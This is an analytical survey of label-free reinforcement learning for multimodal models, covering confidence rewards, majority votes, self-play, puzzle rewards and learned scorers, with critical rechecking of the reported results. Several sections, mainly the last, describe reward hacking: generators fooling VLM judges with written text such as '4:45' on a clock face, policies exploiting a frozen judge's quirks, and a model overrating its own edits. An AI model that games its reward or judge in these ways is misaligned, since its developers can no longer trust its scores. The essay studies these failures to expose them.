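Later work has also used outside signals to constrain the model's scores. In *Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models*, Kou, Chen and colleagues (2026) say that purely self-driven signals are often unstable and prone to drift. They ask a stronger model for one good response to each prompt, and the small model scores its own candidates using that response as a reference. For 1,000 prompts with eight candidates each, this takes 1,000 calls to the stronger model, whereas using it as a judge would take about 8,000. Kou and colleagues prove that the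 resulting training weights preserve the order of the small model's scores, so if the small model scores a false caption above a true one, the weights preserve that mistake.

### Rewarding confidence

When Zhou and colleagues used R_T alone, they were rewarding confidence. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), a theoretical paper on text models, writes such a reward as

r(x, y) = log π(y | x)

where π(y | x) is the probability that the policy assigns to output y for input x. The average reward over the policy's own outputs is

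Σ π(y | x) log π(y | x) = −H

where H is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the policy. Raising this reward is the same as lowering the entropy. The reward reaches its maximum of zero when the policy always produces one output, whether or not that output is correct.

The paper's training rule makes the change in each output's log probability match its previous log probability, up to a constant. If the match is exact, the new probabilities are proportional to the squares of the old ones. For example, if a wrong answer starts at 0.6 and the right one at 0.4, the wrong answer rises to 0.69 after one round, 0.84 after two and 0.96 after three. The right answer would gain in the same way if it started at 0.6.

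This form of the reward also favours short outputs, because every extra token lowers the total. If each token has a probability of 0.8, a 20-token output receives a reward of −4.5 and a 200-token output receives −44.6. A policy could raise its reward by leaving out the description of the image. Averaging over tokens would remove this incentive, but the reward would still push the policy towards a single output.

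Li and colleagues summarise encouraging results from text models. In one study, a self-certainty reward based on the model's output probabilities performed about as well as GRPO and generalised better to unfamiliar tasks. In another, a confidence reward produced large gains from a few training examples. For images, the R_T ablation is less encouraging, with a gain of 1.9 points for the 7B model and almost none for the 13B model.

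Overconfidence is a problem even when accuracy improves. Before training, users can take disagreement among a model's answers as a sign that it may be wrong. Once training has raised the model's confidence in a wrong answer from 60 to 96 per cent, they have little disagreement to notice. The photo-editing model JarvisEvo developed a related problem when it learned to overrate its own edits.

### Taking a vote

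A majority vote replaces the answer key with the model's most common answer. Wei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Post-Training for Multi-Modal LLM Reasoning via GRPO*, introduced a method of this kind called MM-UPT. The policy answers each question several times, a program extracts the answers, and rollout i earns

r_i = 1 if its answer is the most frequent one, otherwise 0

Training then proceeds as in ordinary GRPO.

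Whether the vote helps depends on how often the policy answers a given question correctly. With two possible answers and five independent rollouts, the right answer wins if it appears at least three times.

| Probability of the right answer | Chance that it wins the vote |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 16.3% |
| 0.4 | 31.7% |
| 0.6 | 68.3% |
| 0.9 | 99.1% |

When the probability of the right answer is 0.4, the vote usually selects the wrong one. If three rollouts are wrong and two are right, each wrong rollout gets an advantage of +0.82 and each right one gets −1.22. If training then lowers the probability of the right answer to 0.3, its chance of winning the next vote drops to 16.3 per cent. At a probability of 0.6, the same process favours the right answer. A unanimous vote gives every rollout an advantage of zero, so GRPO neither strengthens nor corrects the answer.

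Wei and colleagues explain the method with a similar calculation and require the right answer to have a probability above 0.5. That is too strict for questions with many possible answers, because the errors may be scattered rather than concentrated on one answer. For example, if the right answer has a probability of 0.4 and six wrong ones have 0.1 each, the right answer wins about 60 per cent of votes among five samples, with ties broken at random.

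A majority vote can be less accurate than a single rollout even when average accuracy is above 50 per cent. Suppose the policy is right 90 per cent of the time on half of its two-option questions and 30 per cent of the time on the other half. Its average accuracy is 60 per cent, but the vote is right on only 57.7 per cent of questions. Such a split is plausible for visual tasks, because a model that misreads a small bar in a chart is likely to misread it in most of its rollouts. Language shortcuts can also produce a unanimous vote, for example when the model ignores an altered map and answers from memory in every rollout.

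### Vote training compared with an answer key

Wei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on three sets of mathematical questions about images, with the answers hidden: Geometry3K (about 2,100 questions), GeoQA (8,000) and MMR1 (7,000). They also had the model write new questions from the images alone and trained it on votes about those questions. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on four mathematical benchmarks. The original model scored 49.5.

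| Source of images and questions | Answer key | Vote | Vote on the model's own questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry3K | 53.2 | 51.2 | 52.3 |
| GeoQA | 51.7 | 52.0 | 52.7 |
| MMR1 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 52.2 |

On Geometry3K, training with the vote produced about half the gain of training with the answer key, and on the other two sets it produced all of it. Wei and colleagues highlight the rise on MathVista from 66.3 to 72.9 with MMR1, but MathVerse results ranged from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 1.0. The differences between columns are small enough that repeated runs could change their order. Vote training on Geometry3K also improved Qwen2.5-VL-3B from 39.0 to 41.7, and two stronger 7B reasoning models by 0.7 and 1.4 points.

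Voting alone does not explain the gain. When Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the model to imitate responses that reached the majority answer, its average stayed between 49.8 and 50.0. GRPO also lowers the probability of minority answers and repeats the vote as the policy changes, which might explain the difference.

The method failed on ThinkLite-11K, a set of questions the model rarely answered correctly. Average accuracy fell to 44.1, more than 5 points below the original model, and scores dropped on all four benchmarks. The calculation predicts this result if errors are concentrated on common wrong answers. Wei and colleagues recommend training on labelled data first, then using votes to refine an already competent model.

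Over 15 training episodes on MMR1, the vote reward rose, entropy fell and benchmark accuracy improved. Wei and colleagues measured entropy over distinct answers, so a group of five rollouts split three to two has an entropy of 0.67 and a unanimous group has zero. They interpret the trend as greater confidence and stability. But growing agreement on wrong answers would produce the same reward and entropy curves, so only the benchmark scores show that training helped. A developer with no answer key for training would still need a small labelled test set to detect a run that made the model worse.

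### One copy asks and another answers

Self-play removes the need for questions as well as answers. In He, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *VisPlay*, two copies of one VLM take turns being trained. The Questioner writes questions about an image, and the Reasoner answers each one several times. If c is the share of answers that agree with the most common one, a properly formatted question earns

r = max(1 − |2c − 1| − d, 0)

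where d is a penalty that grows with the number of similar questions in the group. Ignoring d, a question earns 1 if half the answers agree, 0.2 if nine out of ten agree and nothing if all do. The Questioner therefore has no incentive to ask how many suns are in the sky, and the penalty discourages it from repeating one successful question.

The Reasoner then trains with GRPO on the majority answers, using only questions with c between 0.25 and 0.75. This filter removes easy questions, but it also selects those for which the majority answer is least certain. An ambiguous question that the image doesn't settle, such as whether a man in a photograph is waiting for someone, might split the answers evenly and earn the full reward.

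He and colleagues trained three models on images from a collection of 47,000, without the original questions and answers. The table shows averages over seven benchmarks, calculated from the individual scores because several of the paper's averages don't match them. The second column of results shows the scores when the Reasoner was trained on questions from an untrained Questioner.

| Model | Original | Untrained Questioner | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
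|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30.2 | 39.4 | 45.6 | 46.4 | 48.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 40.4 | 46.1 | 44.0 | 41.0 | 49.9 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 52.4 | 45.8 | 50.9 | 53.8 | 51.3 |

The paper reports that MiMo's average rose from 43.6 before training to 45.7 after three rounds, but its individual scores show a decline of about a point. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the paper reports a result of 38.3 with the untrained Questioner, below the original model. But the individual scores average 46.1, which is better than the first two rounds with a trained Questioner. Training the Questioner may still help by the third round, but the 7B results vary too much to show steady improvement.

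As with Vision-SR1, some of the gain at 3B probably comes from learning the answer format, since the original model scored below chance on both MMMU (20.0 per cent) and HallusionBench (32.8 per cent). After two rounds, its HallusionBench score rose to 95.0 per cent. That is surprisingly high for such a small model, and a language model graded the answers, so I would inspect the graded outputs before treating the gain as a reduction in hallucination.

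VisPlay's narrow lead at 3B over ordinary GRPO, which trains with an answer key, also depends on HallusionBench. He and colleagues report averages of 47.3 for VisPlay and 47.1 for GRPO at 3B, and 48.6 and 50.7 at 7B. Averaging the individual scores without HallusionBench gives 41.9 for VisPlay and 43.7 for GRPO at 3B, and 42.9 and 48.0 at 7B. Self-play still improved both Qwen models on the other six benchmarks, but it did not fully replace correct answers.

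The voted answers became less reliable over time. He and colleagues used an outside model to check questions about 200 images and estimated that the majority answer was correct for 72 per cent of questions in the first round, 65 in the second and 61 in the third. They attribute the decline to harder questions. But another of their measurements shows that the Reasoner's individual answers were right 39.0, 42.5 and 41.5 per cent of the time, if each round's labels came from the Reasoner before that round's training. Voting therefore added 33 points of accuracy in the first round but only about 20 in the third, even though individual accuracy did not fall. This suggests that the Reasoner's wrong answers also became more alike. The estimates have margins of error of 6 or 7 points, so the pattern needs a larger test.

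### A graded reward and a hidden spy

Thawakar, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025), in *EvoLMM*, use the same division of labour but replace the all-or-nothing vote with a graded reward. They found that early answers to questions about images varied so much that a majority-vote reward was often zero, which made training unstable. In EvoLMM, an answer instead earns

r = p^γ × [1 − λ max(0, (w − τ) / τ)]

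where p is the share of sampled answers that match it, w is the number of words before the final answer, τ is a target length, and γ and λ are settings. If five answers are 4, 4, 5, 6 and 7 and γ is 1, each 4 earns 0.4 and each of the others earns 0.2, before any length penalty. This gives the model a signal even when no answer has a majority.

The graded reward makes training smoother, but it still favours the most common answer. It can also keep reinforcing an answer after the vote becomes unanimous. EvoLMM subtracts a moving average of earlier rewards, whereas GRPO subtracts the average for the current group. If the moving average is 0.6, a unanimous answer with a reward of 1 has an advantage of +0.4, so training makes it even more likely. A penalty for drifting from the original model limits this effect.

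The copy that writes questions earns

r = exp(−(H − μ)² / 2σ²)

where H is the entropy of the sampled answers, μ is the target entropy and σ sets the tolerance. With μ = 0.7 and σ = 0.3, for example, a question earns 0.07 if all five answers agree, nearly 1 if they split three to two and 0.01 if all are different. This discourages both trivial questions and wild guessing. It does not distinguish a difficult question from an ambiguous one that happens to produce the right amount of disagreement.

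EvoLMM used unlabelled images to improve Qwen2.5-VL-7B by about 2 to 3 points on mathematical and chart benchmarks. Thawakar and colleagues also report that the questions it generated became more complex over more than 5,000 steps, and that fewer were much too easy or too hard. This is evidence that the questions did not become trivial, but the model could still have given wrong answers confidently.

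*Vision-Zero* (2025) uses a find-the-spy game for self-play. As Thawakar and colleagues describe it, the players see images that differ in a small detail, give clues over several rounds and vote on which of them is the spy. In the basic game, a good clue helps the other players find the spy without revealing too much to the spy. The system made the images, so it can check the votes against the spy's true identity. *Vision-Zero* alternates self-play with training on these checkable answers to keep the players from settling into a poor strategy. It reports gains on reasoning, charts and vision-centred tasks without human labels. However, the altered images come from rendering programs or outside image generators, so the model doesn't create its training signal entirely by itself.

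### Why these methods need a random-reward control

A gain over the original model doesn't prove that a vote or confidence score supplied useful information. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), as summarized in *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a text model for mathematics, improved by 29.1 points on the MATH-500 benchmark when trained on correct rewards and by 21.4 points when trained on random ones. Nearly three quarters of the gain was therefore possible without the answer key, but someone comparing only with the untrained model would have attributed all 29.1 points to it.

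One explanation is GRPO's clipping rule, which limits how much an update can raise a token's probability. If the limit is 20 per cent of the old value, a token at 0.05 can rise only to 0.06, but a token at 0.9 is unaffected because its probability can't exceed 1. Random rewards push each token up and down equally often, but clipping removes more of the upward pushes on rare tokens, so common patterns tend to grow stronger. For Qwen2.5-Math, one such pattern was a code-like style of reasoning that worked well on these problems. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise argues that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes entropy, and that a low-entropy policy can still perform poorly.

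The explanation is disputed. *Checking the Checkers* cites other work that found that the clipping effect was too small to matter and that random rewards also improved models outside the Qwen family. It also describes evidence that Qwen's training data included the test questions. Given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6 per cent of the problems, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. The gains from random rewards largely vanished on the newer AIME 2025 problems.

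These findings matter for votes and confidence scores because both strengthen what a model already tends to do. Many of the multimodal experiments also use Qwen2.5-VL, a relative of the text model in *Spurious Rewards*, and benchmarks older than the model. Yet Wei and colleagues ran no random-reward control, Zhou and colleagues did not train on randomly chosen preferences, and the main VisPlay experiments have no random control. The VisPlay run with an untrained Questioner is a useful comparison for the questions, but its Reasoner still learned from its own votes.

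A good control for MM-UPT would assign the same number of rewards in each group, but at random. If three of five rollouts won the vote, three randomly chosen rollouts would earn the reward instead. The difference in accuracy between the two runs would measure what the vote contributed beyond format practice and the side effects of training. A benchmark newer than the model would reduce the risk that either run was recovering memorised answers.

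The ThinkLite-11K result is some evidence that the content of the vote matters, because training on unreliable votes reduced accuracy instead of raising it as usual. But those questions were also harder, and a reward that consistently favours a wrong answer is more harmful than a random one. The control would also have to be repeated for each model. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained checkpoints of OLMo, an open language model, on correct and random rewards. Early checkpoints barely improved with either, and later ones improved with correct rewards. In mid-training, a stage after pre-training, some runs reached high accuracy even with random rewards.

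## Rewards derived from the image or from the model's own pictures

A program that alters an image can supply a reward that depends less on the model's own outputs than votes or confidence scores do. If the program rotates a photograph by 90 degrees, the correct answer to a question about the angle is 90 degrees, even if most of the model's rollouts give another answer, and nobody has to label the photograph.

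### Puzzles made from unlabelled photographs

*SSL-R1* (Xie, Tonioni and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL on such puzzles with GRPO. It generated 591,000 puzzles of five types from 118,000 photographs in COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes, without using any labels.

| Puzzle | What the program does | What the model must find |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Turns the image by a multiple of 90 degrees and shows both versions | The angle |
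| Visual similarity | Takes two crops from one image and three from others, then distorts them | The crop that matches the reference |
| Inpainting | Masks half of the image | Which of four regions fills the gap |
| Patch ordering | Cuts the image into nine patches and shuffles them | The original order |
| Correspondence | Marks six points, transforms the image and renumbers them | Which points match |

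The program stores the answer when it makes the puzzle. For the first three puzzle types, the reward is 1 for the right choice and 0 otherwise. For ordering and correspondence puzzles, the reward is the fraction of items the model places correctly, so placing six of nine patches correctly gives 0.67. Using the right format adds 0.2.

These puzzles remove the language shortcut, because the wording reveals nothing about the answer. A policy that ignored the images would solve only about a quarter of the rotation puzzles. Unlike the voted answers in VisPlay, the stored answers also can't become less accurate as the policy changes. But like any outcome reward, this one leaves the reasoning unchecked.

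The table shows average accuracy (%) on 13 benchmarks that emphasise visual perception. Visual Jigsaw is an earlier method that trains only on jigsaw puzzles. Xie and colleagues reran it with its published code.

| Model | Before | Visual Jigsaw | SSL-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 54.9 | 56.7 | 58.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 58.9 | 61.8 | 62.8 |

Puzzle training raised the 3B model's accuracy from 51.9 to 61.7 per cent on DA-2K, which tests depth perception, but by less than half a point on three other benchmarks. It also helped ThinkLite-VL-7B, which had already learned to reason through reinforcement learning. That model's score rose from 75.2 to 76.1 on MathVista and from 55.1 to 55.8 on MMMU, so the puzzle training did not reduce its reasoning ability on those tests.

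Training the 3B model on a single type of puzzle raised its average score by 1.5 to 2.1 points, while training on all five types raised it by 3.4. Xie and colleagues conclude that the puzzles teach complementary skills. But the combined run lasted 2,000 steps and the single-puzzle runs only 1,000, so longer training may account for part of the difference.

### Low-level cues and transfer

A policy can solve many of these puzzles without understanding the scene. In the rotation puzzle, it sees both versions of the image, so it can track one bright corner from the top left to the top right. It can order patches by matching lines and colours across the cuts, and similar matching helps with inpainting. Xie and colleagues make colour less useful in the similarity puzzle by randomly blurring the crops, changing their colours or turning them grey, but they describe no such protection for the other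 puzzles. Retraining with gaps between the patches and a different colour shift in each would show how much of the benefit depends on these cues.

Matching small details is useful in some tasks, though. Inpainting gave the largest single-puzzle gain on V*, the visual search benchmark, where the 3B model's accuracy rose from 76.4 to 81.7 per cent, or ten more correct answers out of 191.

A skill learned from puzzles can be narrow. After training on rotations of 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, the 3B model solved 99.7 per cent of new puzzles with those angles. Its accuracy fell to 49.8 per cent when the puzzles also included the four angles halfway between them. This is about the score it would get by solving every puzzle with a familiar angle and none of the others. It may have learned that only four answers were possible, rather than how to measure a rotation.

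Transfer between puzzle types was also limited. The last column below gives the 3B model's range of scores after training on one of the other four types. All figures are percentages.

| Test puzzle | Chance | Before training | After training on another type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity, strong distortion | 25 | 47.3 | 85.0–93.4 |
| Rotation, four angles | 25 | 18.6 | 26.1–32.2 |
| Inpainting, half masked | 25 | 17.7 | 13.6–25.8 |
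| Correspondence, six points | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1–0.3 |
| Ordering, nine patches | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The original model did worse than chance on rotation and inpainting, which suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer. Much of the apparent transfer to rotation may therefore come from practice with the answer format. Only performance on the similarity puzzle improved a lot after training on other puzzle types.

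The 13 benchmarks are better evidence of transfer because they don't consist of these puzzles, but the main experiments include no random-reward control. The comparison with Visual Jigsaw partly makes up for this. Visual Jigsaw's models also practised answering image puzzles, so SSL-R1's lead of 1.0 to 1.6 points over them is less likely to come from formatting alone.

### Editing a problem and recalculating the answer

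A fixed set of puzzles can become too easy. In Xie and colleagues' runs, the rewards for rotation and similarity soon approached their maximum, which left GRPO little to learn from. *VICO* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by training a second model, the EnvRewriter, to edit visual problems while the first, the actor, learns to solve them.

Suppose a question asks for the height of the second bar in a chart, and its value in the table behind the chart is 48. The EnvRewriter changes the value to 54, a program redraws the chart, and the new answer comes from the table. For CLEVR, a dataset of computer-drawn scenes with simple shapes, the EnvRewriter edits the list of objects. The program then recalculates the answer by running a coded version of the question on the new list.

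This works only if the problem has a suitable structure. When a chart question doesn't correspond to a single cell, Lu and colleagues keep the original answer and reject edits if a check finds that it is no longer correct. For natural photographs, they also keep the original answer, but allow edits only outside the region that contains it. The answer could still become wrong if the question is how many dogs are in a photograph and an edit adds one in the background. The stated checks wouldn't catch this, because they reject only edits that touch the protected region or don't render properly.

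The EnvRewriter's reward depends on p, the share of the actor's answers that are correct on the edited problem:

r = exp(−4 (p − 0.5)²)

An edit earns 1 if the actor succeeds half the time, 0.78 if it succeeds three quarters of the time and 0.37 if it always succeeds or always fails. Training also excludes edits whose success rate is too far from one half. VisPlay's reward for questions has a similar shape but depends on agreement among answers, whereas the actor's success rate, p, depends on a stored answer. If an edit makes that answer wrong, a capable actor will nearly always fail, and the EnvRewriter will earn little reward.

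Holding the success rate at one half requires more drastic edits as the actor improves, and these may produce unnatural images. Lu and colleagues model the best target as

p* = 0.5 + ρ (p₀ − 0.5)

where p₀ is the actor's success rate on the unedited problem. The weight ρ runs from 0 to 1 and grows as the harm from editing increases relative to what the actor still has to learn. If the actor solves 90 per cent of the unedited problems and ρ is 0.5, the best target is 0.7. This model predicts that the gains will eventually level off.

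Training on edited CLEVR scenes raised Qwen3-VL-8B's average across nine benchmarks from 63.2 to 68.4. A comparison run labelled "direct GRPO" reached 65.4, and MM-Zero, a self-evolving method applied to the same base model, reached 64.1. Three runs on charts with different starting samples varied by less than 2 per cent, so the lead of 3.0 points over direct GRPO probably isn't just luck in choosing the samples. (Several other rivals have printed averages that are too low. One version of Vision-Zero gets 58.0 on the three general benchmarks, although its individual scores average 62.8. Correcting this does not change VICO's lead.)

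### Learning to score from altered captions

An image has no single correct caption that a program can calculate. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) instead compares a caption with a damaged copy of itself. For example, a program might change "red" to "blue" in "two brown horses beside a red fence". The original should score higher because the edit introduced an error. Other edits replace the end of the caption, shuffle its clauses or substitute a caption from another image.

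The scorer is very small. A frozen Qwen3-VL model reads the image and caption, and the method averages its internal vectors for the caption's tokens at one intermediate layer. Calling that average h, the score is

s = w · h

where w is a list of weights, and these are the only numbers that training changes. The version built on the 2-billion-parameter model has 2,048 of them. For an original caption with score s⁺ and an altered one with score s⁻, the loss is

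−log σ(0.1 (s⁺ − s⁻))

where σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the original's lead grows.

Small edits keep the author, style and usually the length the same, so the scorer has to rely mostly on the facts. When Li, Fan and colleagues instead trained a scorer to prefer human captions to the policy's, it scored 36 per cent on Multimodal RewardBench, below chance, presumably because it had learned to recognise who wrote the caption.

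The method trains the scorer without human preferences, but it uses captions that people wrote, and the researchers chose the layer with a labelled benchmark. The model supplies the image representation but not the standard for a good caption. The same approach works for generated pictures. An image generator draws one picture from the original prompt and another from an altered prompt, starting from the same random noise, and the scorer learns to prefer the picture that matches the original prompt.

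### A better benchmark rank and a worse choice of captions

On VL-RewardBench, which tests whether a scorer picks the better of two responses, the scorer built on the 32-billion-parameter model got 72.4 per cent right, compared with 65.8 per cent for OpenAI's older GPT-4o. However, the same model beat the small scorer by 4.7 points on another benchmark when Li, Fan and colleagues had it write out its judgements. The small scorer's main attraction is therefore its low cost.

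A high benchmark rank also did not mean that a scorer was useful. Li, Fan and colleagues trained two scorers on different quarters of their altered captions. The edits in one quarter strongly affected CLIP's match between image and text, while those in the other barely did. The two scorers got 60.3 and 59.7 per cent on Multimodal RewardBench, but were 6.4 points apart on the hallucination questions in VL-RewardBench.

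The practical test was best-of-N selection, in which a policy writes several candidates and the scorer chooses one. With 16 candidates per prompt, the scorers trained on altered captions chose captions with about as many hallucinations as the policy's default output, even though much better candidates were available. On MathVista and MMMU, majority voting beat these scorers by 1.4 to 3.8 points.

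The scorers did help on a set of hard questions where the policy's majority answer was wrong 32 per cent of the time. On these questions, the 2B scorer beat the majority vote by 10.8 points and the 8B scorer beat it by 7.2, although the 8B scorer ranks higher on VL-RewardBench. But the untrained model's probability for each answer worked about as well, beating the vote by 9.2 points.

The mathematics suggests why benchmark success doesn't carry over. Ignoring some complications, the ideal score for caption y of image x is

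s* = (1/β) log [p(y | x) / q(y | x)] + constant

where p is the probability of the caption among originals, q is its probability among altered captions, and β is 0.1. The scorer therefore learns how much a caption resembles an original rather than one of the program's edits. A policy that adds a plausible but absent dog to a beach scene may produce nothing that looks like a swapped colour word.

Li, Fan and colleagues therefore trained the scorer on the policy's own mistakes. In this bootstrap loop, the policy generated several candidates, an automatic verifier marked each right or wrong, and the scorer learned to separate the two. For captions, the verifier was CHAIR, which checks mentioned objects against COCO's object labels. For short-answer questions, the verifier checked for an exact match with the answer key.

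After training on 3,462 such pairs, the scorer chose captions with a hallucination rate 5.1 points below that of the policy's default output. It was the most useful scorer for captions, but it scored only 61.5 per cent on VL-RewardBench, below the 2B (66.9) and 8B (68.2) scorers trained on altered captions. Developers choosing by benchmark rank would therefore have rejected it.

This part of the method uses labels again, and CHAIR was used both to mark the training pairs and to measure the improvement. The result therefore shows fewer mentions of absent COCO objects, but not necessarily fewer false colours or invented actions.

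It is also unclear how much the scorer helps when it is used to train a policy. One round of DPO on pairs chosen by a scorer trained on altered captions reduced the policy's CHAIR rate from 44.6 to 39.0 per cent. Pairs labelled by the verifier reduced it to 41.4, and randomly labelled pairs to 41.2. Random labels, which carry no information about which caption is better, therefore produced more than half of the largest reduction.

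Li, Fan and colleagues repeated the loop with generated pictures, using an object detector as the verifier. On 160 difficult prompts, a picture chosen at random from 12 passed the detector's checks 76.5 per cent of the time. Choosing with a scorer trained on 3,000 verified pairs raised this rate by 5.4 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.5 to 10.3). CLIP raised it by 3.0 points without that training, and a scorer trained only on altered captions lowered it by 6.5 points.

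### Judging a picture by reading it back

Some newer models, called unified multimodal models, can both interpret and generate images, but they often recognise details that they can't reliably draw. *Learning to Generate via Understanding* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents GvU, a method that uses a model's ability to interpret images to train its ability to generate them.

The model draws several pictures from a text prompt, then reads each picture and calculates how probable the prompt would be as its description. The reward for a picture is

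R = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_L)^(1/L)

where L is the number of tokens in the prompt and p_j is the probability of token j, given the picture and the earlier tokens. Taking the L-th root keeps long prompts from scoring lower just because they contain more tokens.

Suppose a prompt has four tokens, and three of them have a probability of 0.5 with either of two pictures. The fourth, "three", has a probability of 0.6 with the picture that shows three benches and 0.1 with the picture that shows two. The rewards are 0.52 and 0.33, so GRPO reinforces the picture with the right number of benches. Pan and colleagues call this a token-level reward, but it combines the tokens' probabilities into one number for the whole picture, so GRPO has no information about which part of the picture raised the probability of "three".

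Training used 50,000 prompts and no outside images. It raised the GenEval score of X-Omni, the starting model, from 0.68 to 0.81. GenEval uses an object detector to check counts, colours and positions. On GenEval++, which has harder prompts and uses GPT-4.1 as a judge, the score rose from 0.282 to 0.404. A version of X-Omni that understood images about as well but scored only 0.21 on GenEval improved to about 0.50, which fits the idea that the method exploits the gap between how well a model understands images and how well it generates them.

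Pan and colleagues also report that learning to draw improved the model's understanding, but the evidence is weak. Scores on five subtasks of the benchmark MMT-Bench rose by 1.4 to 5.1 points, but the overall score rose only from 49.76 to 49.92, so scores on other subtasks must have fallen. Scores on five of six other understanding benchmarks fell slightly.

In GvU, the current model calculates the reward, so the reader changes as training updates the weights it shares with the generator. A frozen copy of the starting model is used only in the penalty for drifting too far. A rising reward therefore doesn't prove that the pictures are improving. If training made the model expect phrases such as "two birds on the left" regardless of the picture, the reward would rise for every picture. GRPO would largely cancel this shift within a group, but the reward curve would still go up. JarvisEvo's inflated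 scores for its own edits are another reason to measure quality separately.

### Rewarding useful thoughts with a frozen copy

*Latent Reasoning in Continuous Space for Unified Multimodal Models* (Jeon, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives the frozen copy a larger role. Its method, LARC, has a model reason before it draws, partly in words and partly in latent steps. In a latent step, the model feeds one of its internal vectors back into itself without converting it to a word. Because nobody can specify the correct vectors in advance, the reward measures whether they help to predict a target picture.

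Let c be the prompt, x the target picture and h the internal vectors from the model's reasoning. The information-gain reward is

r_IG = log p_ref(x | c, h) − log p_ref(x | c)

where p_ref is the probability according to a frozen copy of the model, saved after supervised fine-tuning. The reward is positive if the reasoning makes the target more probable than the prompt alone does.

The model can't calculate these probabilities directly, so Jeon and colleagues approximate the difference. They add noise to the target picture and measure the frozen copy's error in predicting how to restore it, once with the reasoning and once without. Both measurements use the same noise, which makes the comparison less random. If the error is 0.30 without the reasoning and 0.27 with it, the reward is about 0.03. If the reasoning raises the error to 0.33, the reward is about −0.03.

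The total reward is

R = r_IG + λ r_div

where r_div is the average difference in direction between pairs of latent steps and λ is its weight. This second term discourages the model from repeating the same vector at every step. It rewards variety whether or not the variety is useful, so a large λ could encourage steps that differ without carrying information.

The policy can't raise its reward by changing the scorer, because the scorer is frozen. It also can't copy the target into its reasoning, because the target isn't in its input when it reasons. It could still find vectors that exploit the frozen copy's quirks, as policies can with any fixed judge.

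Jeon and colleagues describe this stage as free of ground-truth supervision. It needs no labels for the reasoning, but every reward requires a target picture from their training data. Using one target also penalises legitimate alternatives. If the prompt asks for a dog on a beach, reasoning that leads to a brown dog on the left may score poorly when the target has a white one on the right. The policy could also earn reward by learning the usual style of the target pictures, which has little to do with following the prompt.

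The starting model was BAGEL, a unified model. The table shows its results after each stage of training.

| Training | GenEval | OneIG-Bench | Image editing | Visual reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.76 | 20.43 | 7.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.83 | 0.81 | 21.46 | 9.7 |
| With reinforcement learning | 0.88 | 0.87 | 22.51 | 11.7 |

(OneIG-Bench tests how well pictures follow varied prompts. The editing column measures how well the edited area matches its description, and the last column is accuracy on MIRA, in per cent.)

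Reinforcement learning improved all four results, and on GenEval it added more than fine-tuning did. But the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the information-gain reward from the effects of the variety term and further training. A useful control would pair each prompt with the wrong target picture. If the scores still rose, the reward's information about the intended picture could not be the main cause.

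### How a picture can satisfy its judge without following the prompt

Image rewards are open to hacking even when the generator's weights never change. Sabour, Albergo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Scaling of Diffusions with Flow Maps*, use a reward to steer the generation of a single picture. At each stage, their method predicts the finished picture from the current noisy one, has a VLM judge the prediction, and adjusts the picture in the direction that raises the judge's score. The judge answers a yes-or-no question, and the reward is

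r = σ(logit for "yes" − logit for "no")

where a logit is the model's raw score for a possible answer. A lead of 2 for "yes" gives a reward of 0.88.

One of their prompts asks for an analogue clock showing exactly 4:45, which image generators often get wrong. The intended solution is to move the hands, but a search could also find an image with "4:45" written on the clock face and the hands at some other time. If the judge reads the writing and answers "yes", the reward is high although the clock is wrong. Asking the judge whether the hands show 4:45 and telling it to ignore any writing would close this loophole but not others.

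Sabour and colleagues acknowledge that the questions "must be written with sufficient detail" to keep the search from exploiting loopholes. Their standard question asks whether the prompt is a correct caption and includes an instruction to answer "no" if the picture is not clear and sharp. Without that instruction, a blurry picture with the right objects could score well.

A different VLM from the one that guided the search evaluated the pictures. The average score it gave rose from 58.2 per cent for the basic generator to 75.6 per cent with the full method. Using a second VLM makes the gain more credible, but any VLM that reads text well might accept a written time.

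Training on such rewards can make these exploits more common. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines rewards for human preference and aesthetic quality, represented by the HPS score, and rewards for how well the picture matches the prompt. The matching rewards include the object detector Grounding DINO and ORM, a fine-tuned multimodal model.

According to the study, such rewards are vulnerable because each one captures only part of what makes a picture good. A detector can correctly count three benches in a picture even if they look melted. A preference score might favour a beautiful picture that has two benches instead of three. Combining the rewards covers more of the goal, but a policy can still exploit any flaw that all of them miss.

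*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines reward hacking as reward scores rising while people judge the pictures to be worse. According to the paper, developers often stop training before the pictures collapse, but this leaves the cause in place.

By that definition, a test for reward hacking needs people's judgements as well as the reward. Pan and colleagues report no such test for GvU. In their closest check, they removed words for number, colour or position from the prompts and recalculated the reward for the same pictures. The reward fell, which they interpret as a sign that it is sensitive to detail. But removing words also changes how predictable the rest of the prompt is. Replacing "three" with "four" would test more directly whether the reward falls when the description is false.

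Something similar to the written clock time may be possible with GvU. If a picture contains the words "three benches", the model may assign the prompt a very high probability even if the picture shows only one bench. The gain on GenEval is some evidence that this was not the main strategy, because an object detector wouldn't count the words as benches. The GenEval++ result is weaker evidence, because GPT-4.1 does the grading and can read words in a picture.

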